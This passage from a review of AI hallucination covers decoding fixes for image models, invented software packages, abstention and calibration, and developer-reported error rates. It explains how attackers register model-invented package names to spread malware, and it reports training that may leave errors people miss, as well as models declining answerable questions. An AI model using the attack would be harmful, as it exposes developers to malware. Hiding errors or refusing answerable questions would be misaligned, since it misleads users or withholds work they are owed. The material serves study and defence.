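The crude rule did better than VCD in both settings. VCD also made the model accept absent objects two to four times as often (last column), which is more damaging because VCD is meant to prevent that error. Accuracy in the random setting rose only because the model also recognized more of the objects that were present.

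The critique also concerns sampling. When asked whether a photo contained a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers "no", but sampling answers "yes" 8.8% of the time. VCD discards candidates less than a tenth as likely as the top one. This removes "yes", so sampling gives the correct answer even without VCD's contrast between images.

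Yin and colleagues applied this limit alone to questions about GQA, another photo collection. In the adversarial setting, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, nearly matching the 76.4% of full VCD. In the random setting, it accounted for only 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain. Plain greedy decoding scored 80.9% on the adversarial questions, well above VCD with sampling.

### The same test on free descriptions

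POPE's yes/no format might hide a benefit that appears in ordinary captions, so Bendre and colleagues asked three models, including the open 2025 models Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, to describe 500 COCO photos in detail. They measured CHAIR-S, the share of captions with an invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
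| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Limit on candidates alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding, which needs no second prediction, was best for every model. The comparison does not include caption length or recall, so some of greedy decoding's advantage could come from shorter or less complete captions. Even so, a developer who wants fewer invented objects should try it before adding contrastive decoding. When Yin and colleagues added VCD to greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S rose from 21.6% to 25.4% in their setup.

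Bendre and colleagues also looked inside LLaVA-1.5 for the reason. A probe could detect whether an object was present from the model's eighth layer onwards, but VCD's adjustment did not use that information. It pushed 96.5% of the model's wrong yes answers further towards yes. The adjustment separated wrong yes answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. SID's adjustment reached 0.69 but still pushed most wrong answers in the wrong direction.

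Their evidence from captions is weaker. VCD raised the scores of 66.5% of the words for invented objects in LLaVA's captions and 61.1% of the words for real ones. The model chose these words partly because VCD had raised their scores, so it is unsurprising that most of the scores rose.

### Replies from newer decoding methods

Papers on newer methods use stricter tests to address these problems. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) compares its method with others on LLaVA-1.5 under greedy decoding, to rule out chance gains from sampling. It reports that its method had the best result on adversarial POPE questions and the lowest CHAIR scores. This answers the objection about sampling for that method, but not for VCD.

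*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the imbalance between yes and no answers alongside accuracy, and reports that its method reduced the average imbalance by 15.59% compared with greedy decoding. A better balance does not prove better vision, since the rule of answering yes in close cases also improved the balance. Yin and colleagues, like Huang, recommend reporting the right answers that a method makes wrong.

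### Changing attention to the image

Other methods are meant to make the model use the image more. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) rearranges the image tokens in a concentric order and changes which of them can attend to one another. POPE accuracy rose by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points over the baseline on three photo collections, and was 1.0 to 4.5 points higher than with VCD. However, developers have to train the model with the new arrangement.

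Some methods need no retraining. Huang describes one that moves attention away from "sink" tokens, which absorb attention without being useful, and towards the image. Another edits the stored keys and values during prefill, when the model processes the prompt. Because the edit happens before the model writes anything, it may weaken a detail that matters later. Reducing the model's reliance on expectations can also prevent sensible inferences when an image is blurred or partly hidden.

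### Training on corrected descriptions

RLHF-V, a 2024 method by Tianyu Yu, Yuan Yao and colleagues, trains a model on corrections written by people. If a model describes a man in a red coat and the coat is blue, an annotator changes only that word, and the two descriptions form a preference pair with the corrected one preferred. The descriptions have nearly the same length and style, so the training signal concentrates on the error. Corrections can also cover attributes and relations, which POPE and CHAIR don't measure.

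The main drawback is that a person has to compare every sentence with the image. RLAIF-V, by some of the same researchers, uses feedback from AI models instead. Another drawback is that the model might never have written the corrected text itself, so the pairs may not match its own output. OPA-DPO, a 2025 method, addresses this mismatch.

Reinforcement learning on current models has modestly reduced hallucination in free descriptions. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained three open models by rewarding correct answers to questions about images. CHAIR-S fell from 33.4% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B but only from 29.6% to 28.8% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a newer relative of LLaVA.

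### Checking a caption with an object detector

Woodpecker, a 2024 method by Shukang Yin, Chaoyou Fu and colleagues, corrects a finished caption without retraining the model that wrote it. The system picks out the objects the caption mentions and uses an object detector to look for them in the image. A language model then rewrites the caption to match what the detector found. If the caption mentions two dogs and the detector finds one, the system can correct the number instead of deleting the sentence.

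The detector's evidence does not depend on the captioning model, so the two are less likely to make the same error. But the system has to run several extra models for each caption, and these add their own errors. If the detector misses a small or partly hidden object, the rewrite may remove a true statement. Detecting a boat also doesn't establish whether it is wooden, so attributes need a separate check.

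### Errors that people miss

People can check a caption by looking at the image, but they catch some errors much more easily than others. Pang and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning leaves behind the errors that are hardest to catch. They had 65 volunteers judge claims about images. Five people judged each claim, with a limit of 20 seconds. For a photo of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

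The team classed an error as obvious if at least 80% of people caught it, and as elusive if at most 40% caught it or if 60% caught it but typically took more than 12 seconds. The resulting dataset, ITHV, has 1,114 obvious errors, 715 elusive ones and 899 correct items.

They first trained models with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. Their own version, DAPO-V, adds a larger penalty for errors that people tend to miss:

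r = 1 for a correct answer, or −k × (1 − a) for a wrong one

Here *a* is the share of people who judged the item correctly, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. At the starting *k* of 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 if 80% of people judged the item correctly and 0.4 if only 20% did. The software raises *k* when the average weighted error exceeds a chosen budget and lowers it when the error is below. DAPO-V also omits the usual division by the group's standard deviation, because that division would cancel the difference between the penalties.

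In the human test, ten people judged 100 false sentences from each version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 without knowing which model had written each sentence. The first two columns show accuracy on ITHV questions about images the model had not trained on.

| Training | Obvious errors | Elusive errors | False sentences people caught | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 s |
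| DAPO | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.2 s |
| DAPO-V | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.8 s |

Ordinary DAPO made the model more accurate, but people caught a smaller share of its remaining errors. Training may have removed mostly obvious errors, leaving ones that were harder to spot on average, rather than teaching the model to write deceptive descriptions. The experiment did not count errors per description, so it does not show whether users would miss more errors in total. If a model went from ten errors to seven and detection fell from 70% to 60%, the number missed would fall from 3 to 2.8.

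People caught more of the errors after the models were trained with DAPO-V. Across the three models, accuracy on elusive errors was 5.8 to 9.7 points higher than with ordinary DAPO, and scores on MMMU, a test of general ability with images, did not fall. The adaptive penalty may matter less than the weighting, since a fixed penalty brought LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 to 63.8% on elusive errors. A fixed penalty also gave both Qwen models slightly higher overall accuracy than DAPO-V.

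The human test covered only one model, which was prompted to make "bold inferences" about unclear details so that it would produce enough errors. Detection rates for ordinary descriptions could be quite different. DAPO-V also requires several human judgments for each error in its training data, while ordinary DAPO does not.

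## Invented packages, functions and APIs in code

Models that write code sometimes refer to software that does not exist. Most programs depend on packages, which are collections of code that other people have published, and on the functions inside them. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. When asked for code to monitor a JavaScript program, it wrote:

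`const { NodeSDK } = require('@opentelemetry/auto');`

A model may write code that loads the package `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist, so the program stops with an error. Models can also invent functions in real packages. For example, a call to `math.average` in Python fails because the `math` module has no such function.

### How an invented name becomes an attack

An invented package name is also a security risk, because someone can register it. Python and JavaScript developers get most packages from two public registries, PyPI and npm, where anyone can publish. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the names it invents and publish malware under them. If the model later gives a developer the same name and the developer installs the package, the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

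Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly suggesting a nonexistent package called huggingface-cli. As a test, Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though download counts can include automated traffic.

Invented package names can also spread without an attacker. Aikido, a security company, traced one such name, react-codeshift, to a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents. The name seems to blend those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Agents were already trying to run the nonexistent package when an Aikido researcher claimed the name in January 2026.

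### How often names recur

An attacker gains little from a package name that a model invents only once. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) measured how often models invent package names and how often they repeat them. The researchers generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. They collected package names from install commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list.

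Models invented 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names they generated, including 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. When 500 prompts that had produced an invented name were each run ten more times, the same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Attackers can therefore find many of the recurring names by repeating prompts. They would find few by guessing typing errors, since only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

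### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues tested three remedies on two open models. For retrieval, they built a database of statements about what popular packages do and added the five most relevant to each prompt. For self-checking, the model judged whether each package it had named was valid and tried again if not, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they trained the models on their own earlier responses after removing the invented package names. The last two columns show the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test.

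| Method | Invented names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval, DeepSeek | HumanEval, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% | – | – |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% | 25.3% | 16.4% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% | – | – |

Fine-tuning reduced invented names the most but halved DeepSeek's score on HumanEval. One possible reason is that the training examples paired prompts and code with lists of packages, which trained the model to list packages instead of writing programs. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to label any package valid.

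### Rates in 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November. The second column counts every package reference in the output, and the third counts answers with at least one invented name.

| Model | Invented package references | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
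| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did about as well as the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of affected answers partly because it gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

The rates are close to the 5.2% for commercial models in 2024, but this doesn't prove that models have stopped improving. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them.

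The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Of 2,282 invented names, only 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of the new owners uploaded malware. Churilov had accidentally made the list of shared names public, but those names were registered no more often than the others, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

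Small models still do much worse. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight open models with one to eight billion weights to recommend packages, and between 16% and 48% of the names were invented. They also found that earlier measurements counted modules that come with Python, such as `math`, as invented because they are not on PyPI. Counting them this way would have raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%, so some of the rates from 2024 may be too high.

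The next table gives the average share of invented names across the eight models, calculated from the paper's results for each one.

| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 22% | 23% | 35% | 38% |
| Greedy decoding | 19% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| Self-checking | 19% | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| DoLa | 32% | 35% | 47% | 38% |
| Retrieval | 11% | 36% | 12% | 13% |

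Retrieval worked best in three languages but made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm index or search settings. DoLa, which contrasts a model's layers, did very badly on the two DeepSeek models. On the other six it averaged 23%, slightly worse than the 22% for greedy decoding, the simplest method.

All the methods did much worse when the prompt contained made-up package names. With such prompts, 81% to 95% of the packages recommended for Ruby did not exist.

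### Checks that prose does not allow

Software can check code without relying on the memory of the model that wrote it. It can look up a package name in PyPI's complete list of the packages it holds, whereas no one can list every true sentence about history. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, rejects many undefined names. A type checker finds calls that pass the wrong kind of value, such as a number where a function needs text. Tests run the program and compare its output with the expected result.

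A registry check is the simplest defense, but it only establishes that a package name exists. Spracklen and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat it by publishing a package under the invented name. A list of trusted packages is safer, but someone has to keep it up to date.

### Documentation for rare APIs

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a package or service offers to other programs. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested whether documentation helps models call these functions correctly. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks, each requiring one function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted a function as rare if it appeared at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and common if it appeared more than 100 times.

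The model first writes a function call. The software uses this call to search for documentation and adds what it finds to the prompt, and the model tries again. The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, named the right function with acceptable arguments.

| Documentation | Common functions | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
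| Only when needed | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Always adding documentation helped the model with rare functions but did great harm with common ones, which it usually knew already. The harm arose largely because Jain and colleagues had deliberately set the search to find the right page only half the time, and the wrong pages led the model away from correct calls. In tests on a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, the search had to be right more than 80% of the time to avoid harm.

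In the last version, the software gives the model documentation only if the function in its first draft does not exist or the model seems unsure of the function's name. The software treats the model as unsure if any token in the name has a probability below 0.8. Under this rule, GPT-4o received documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

### Restricting decoding to valid code

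Constrained decoding prevents some errors by blocking tokens that cannot lead to valid code. If *s* is the text so far, the software allows the next token *t* only if

some continuation c makes s + t + c valid

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to package names. Suppose a list contains only "numpy", "numba" and "pandas", and the model has written "num". The software allows "py" and "ba" but gives "eric" a probability of zero, because no listed name begins with "numeric". The model can end the name only once it matches an entry on the list. Outside install commands, the model generates text as usual.

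PackMonitor eliminated invented package names for all five models tested because it prevents a model from writing a name that is not on its list in an install command. It added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response and did not lower HumanEval scores. The model can still write an unlisted name in an import statement, choose a real package that is wrong for the task, or recommend malware if the list includes it. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which users of commercial models often lack.

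*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to keep TypeScript code consistent with the language's types. In one example, CodeLlama 34B had stored a number in `num` and started to write `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` requires text. Without the constraint, the model finished the call and produced an error. The constraint blocked that ending, and the model added `.toString()` to convert the number to text first.

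Checking types matters more than checking grammar, since only 6% of the compiler errors in the tests were syntax errors. The type constraint more than halved compiler errors when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. But the share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 62% or 63%.

### Running the code

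In a coding agent, a model can edit files, install packages and run programs. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can look for the right name. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction needs reliable outside feedback of this kind. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and may run malware before the agent has tested anything. Agents therefore need to check a package's source before installing it, or work in an isolated environment where malware can do little damage. Churilov's rates do not cover agents, which could search a registry before naming a package.

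Code that runs may still use a real function wrongly. Suppose a shop wants prices rounded to the nearest pound, with 50 pence always rounded up. A model might use Python's `round`, which rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 3.5 becomes 4 but 2.5 becomes 2. The program runs without type errors, but some prices are wrong. CloudAPIBench would also miss many errors of this kind, because it checks a call's form and not its result.

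*Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a study that classified hallucinations in code by hand, found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially frequent. A compiler can't detect these conflicts because it has no access to the requirements, so finding them takes tests or a human reviewer. In the shop example, a test would catch the error only if it included a price such as £2.50. If the model also writes the tests, they may check for the same wrong result.

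## What fewer errors cost in answers and detail

A model can make fewer errors because it knows more, because it declines the questions it would have got wrong, or merely because it declines more questions. To tell these apart, Huang splits the error rate into coverage, *C* (the share of questions answered), and the selective error rate, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. Their product is the error rate over all questions:

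error rate over all questions = C × selective error rate

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The table shows two ways of halving its errors by abstaining.

| Policy | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective error rate | Error rate over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 60 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Declines half at random | 50% | 30 | 20 | 40% | 20% |
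| Declines 20 it would get wrong | 80% | 60 | 20 | 25% | 20% |

Random abstention removes half the right answers, and each remaining answer is as likely to be wrong as before. If a paper reported only the last column, random abstention would still appear to halve hallucination.

Released models differ in a similar way. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up OpenAI's SimpleQA, which contained wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. It tested models on 1,000 of the questions without web search. The last two columns follow from the paper's other figures.

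| Model | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 43.7% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 16.3% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 62.6% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 63% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-4o, but the share of its answers that were wrong was almost as high. Newer models have since replaced all five.

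### Calibration and discrimination

To decline the right questions, a model needs a confidence signal that differs between its right and wrong answers. Good calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 60%, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to withhold. The second gives 50 answers a confidence of 90%, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 a confidence of 30%, of which 15 are right. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but withholding its low-confidence answers removes 35 of its 40 errors, but also 15 of its 60 right answers.

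The two models differ in discrimination. AUROC, the usual measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance, and the second has an AUROC of about 0.81.

### The price in right answers

Yona and colleagues simulated how many right answers are lost to abstention at different levels of discrimination. They generated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions that resemble those of real models. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any loss would come from the overlap alone. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71. The table shows what it takes to cut errors from 25% to 5%, per 100 questions. The last three columns are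 calculated from the share of right answers withheld.

| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Right | Wrong | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 7% |

The simulation's 5% target counts errors over all questions, including those the model declines. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model meets that target by withholding more than half of its right answers, and about one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. Under the same two distributions, the model would have to withhold about 97% of its right answers to reach a selective error rate of 5%, which counts only the answers it gives. That figure depends heavily on the shape the simulation assumes for the distributions at very high confidence, but the choice of error rate clearly matters.

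Most published signals for factual questions have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, a 2024 method that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC was at most 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. The 52% loss therefore applies to signals at the weak end of the range. If a quarter of the model's answers were wrong initially, using a typical signal would probably remove between a third and a half of the right ones.

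### More facts or better self-knowledge?

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models have gained facts but little self-knowledge. They support this with a plot of SimpleQA Verified results that compares each model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempted. Most models answer nearly every question, so the two figures are almost equal and the models lie near the diagonal. Models that often abstain lie to the left, with fewer correct answers overall. No model comes near the top right corner, where both figures are high.

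The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a model that knew exactly which questions it would get wrong could not reach that corner just by abstaining, because abstaining does not supply missing facts. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had declined exactly the questions it got wrong, its attempted accuracy would have been 100%, but its overall accuracy would still have been 55%. The plot also compares different models, so it cannot show how many right answers Claude Opus 4 gave up by abstaining. Measuring that would require making it answer every question. The choice of questions may matter too. When Haas and colleagues removed duplicates, they preferred to keep questions that three earlier models had all answered incorrectly, which probably left fewer questions that models answer correctly with confidence.

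Yona and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the ability did not transfer to hallucinations. They suggest that a model can report a violation because it has some internal record of it, but may represent a false birthday the same way as a true one. This fits the conjecture, though training aimed directly at factual errors might still work. Some researchers think that models do represent the truth and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such representation covers all obscure facts.

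### Teaching a model when to answer

Developers can train abstention directly by charging for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen threshold. A model with a probability *c* of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive only if *c* exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 3), while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 (0.6 − 0.4 × 3).

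TruthRL, which subtracts one point for an error, fixes *t* at 0.5. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states in the prompt. An earlier attempt had failed, with the model abstaining equally often at every threshold. He and colleagues traced much of the failure to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and six are wrong, the division cancels the effect of the penalty:

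| Threshold | Reward, right / wrong | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 / −1 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1.5 / −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 / −9 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 7.5 / −2.5 |

They therefore removed the division. Very high thresholds would then dominate training, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards at those thresholds. This scaling does not affect when answering is worthwhile.

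With these changes, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. Per 100 questions, the model gave roughly 16 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer right ones.

Results varied greatly between subjects. The next table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter model. The shortfall is how far accuracy on attempted questions fell below the stated threshold, averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%.

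| Test | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall, ordinary RL | Shortfall, trained on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 22.1 points | 0.0 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.1% | 10.8 points | 7.2 points |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 20.0% | 26.5 points | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |

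On mathematics, the model learned to decline the problems it would get wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, its shortfall of 36.8 points is very poor, since a model that was never right would have a shortfall of 45. Its penalty-adjusted score there rose from −0.31 to −0.13 because it declined many more questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions more often come from missing facts, which leaves the model with less information to work with. The training data also included mathematics but neither of the two fact tests, which may explain part of the gap.

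These results are consistent with Yona and colleagues' conjecture, which is about how well a model's confidence separates true answers from false ones. The results show that a model can learn to act on that confidence. Binary RAR, the most favourable earlier result, fits both. It removed more than half of a model's wrong answers on PopQA and few of its right ones, but a signal with an AUROC of about 0.76, well within the published range, could achieve that. Kalai and colleagues are right that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. But on obscure facts, a model that abstained enough to eliminate hallucinations would also withhold many right answers.

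### Benchmarks that charge for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty that works the same way, and they want benchmark questions to state it. They call this an "open rubric" in the *Nature* version of their paper. A test with an open rubric also measures whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. The researchers would rather convert existing benchmarks than add new hallucination tests, because hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

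The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, while another answers 50 and gets 35 right. The first ranks higher on accuracy, but with *t* at 0.5 it scores 40 − 60 = −20, and the second scores 35 − 15 = 20. With *t* at 0.75, they score −140 and −10, so both do worse than a model that declines every question.

The best-known test with such a penalty is the one that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, developed at the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software, and its index is

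100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

which corresponds to a *t* of 0.5. Only three of 36 models scored above zero at launch, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right more often, on 39% of questions compared with 36%, but was wrong on about 49%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined everything would have come fourth.

They also report a "hallucination rate", unusually defined as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but it answered 16% of the questions correctly. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions and, leaving aside partly correct answers, on more than half of those it attempted.

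In 2026, researchers used penalties and credit for abstaining in their own studies, but several of the most familiar benchmarks did not yet include them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) scores accepted answers with the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K still give no credit for declining.

Partial credit for abstaining does not always remove the incentive to guess. *VB* (2026), a test of what is visible in an image, gives 0.25 points for abstaining, nothing for a wrong answer, and points equal to the model's stated confidence for a right one. The answer is one of two labels, so a random guess stated with 100% confidence earns 0.5 points on average, twice as much as abstaining. The rule also encourages overconfidence, since stating higher confidence raises the score for a right answer without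 lowering it for a wrong one.

Penalties also increase the effect of grading mistakes on a model's score. With *t* at 0.75, a model loses 4 points instead of 1 when the grader marks its right answer wrong. The original SimpleQA grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues now accept a range of values for such questions.

### Hedging

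A model can also answer while saying that it is unsure. Suppose it has 100 answers, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 60%. Withholding them all avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers, while giving them all without qualification presents 40 wrong answers as facts. Yona and colleagues propose giving all 100 with a hedge that reflects the model's confidence. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, so wrong answers with an honest hedge are excluded.

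The obvious objection is that a hedge on every answer tells the reader nothing. A model that is right 60% of the time and always adds "I'm about 60% sure" is calibrated, but its hedges do not help anyone decide which answers to check. Yona and colleagues therefore ask for faithful uncertainty, in which the wording of each claim matches the model's internal confidence in it. They define

confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the claim

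decisiveness = probability that a reader would give the claim, judging by its wording alone

faithfulness = 1 − average gap between decisiveness and confidence

For example, suppose a model says that someone was born in 1961, then gives a different year in four of ten further attempts. Its confidence is 0.6. "She was born in 1961" might have a decisiveness of 0.95, for a faithfulness of 0.65, while "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" might score close to 1. The final measure gives equal weight to each level of confidence, so that a model can't score well just because most of its answers have similar confidence. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5, and leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

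Faithful uncertainty should be easier to achieve than eliminating errors, because a model's wording only has to match its own confidence, not the facts. This is also its main limit, since a model that gives the same wrong date every time will state it confidently and still count as faithful. Hedging doesn't make the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a reader who ignores every hedged answer loses the same right answers as with abstention. But hedging lets the reader decide which answers to use and check the doubtful claims that matter. An agent could also use the model's uncertainty to decide when to search, and models with search tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified.

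Training a model to hedge well is difficult. A fixed set of training examples becomes outdated as the model learns, so it may teach the model to hedge on questions it can now answer correctly. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of using its own confidence. Most benchmarks give little credit for hedging. In SimpleQA Verified, "I think it was 1962" counts as wrong despite the hedge if the year was 1961, and a list of candidates without a choice counts as no attempt.

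### Reporting the cost

Evaluations should report coverage and the number of right answers alongside the error rate, preferably at several thresholds. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the curve of right answers against errors, because a method that only makes a model more cautious moves it along the existing curve, while a better method gives more right answers at the same error rate. They also recommend testing the model on other tasks, since training it to decline obscure questions may make it evasive about familiar ones.

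Refusals of answerable questions need to be counted separately, using a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. *Dr. No* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of the scores on the two kinds of question in one such test, AbstentionBench. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the unanswerable questions and 0% on the answerable ones, so its harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. Huang adds that measuring whole-answer refusals is too coarse when a document supports part of an answer. If the document gives the place of an event but not the date, the best response gives the place and withholds the date.

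For long answers, the relevant measure is informativeness instead of coverage. Evaluations should report the number of supported claims alongside factual precision. For example, biographies generated with Binary RAR lost more than half their claims but almost none of the correct ones. A combined score such as F1@K can hide whether precision or the number of supported claims changed. A joint score for truth and informativeness can also hide which one changed, as in DoLa's results for LLaMA-33B.

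Studies should report user preference separately, because people may prefer a detailed, decisive answer that contains more errors. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this objection to hedging and reply that a model can flag a single date or line of code without interrupting the rest of the answer, but they do not report a user study. A fair study would show people complete sets of answers, including refusals, and record which set they prefer and how often they accept a false claim.

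## What developers report for released models, and what outside tests find

Most of the experiments so far used small open models. Outsiders cannot see how companies train commercial models, so the evidence about those models consists of error rates that developers publish or others measure.

### From o3 to GPT-5

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, made more factual errors than the older o1. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48% of the time on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. The rate for o1 was less than half that of o3. On SimpleQA, the rates were 44% for o1, 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini.

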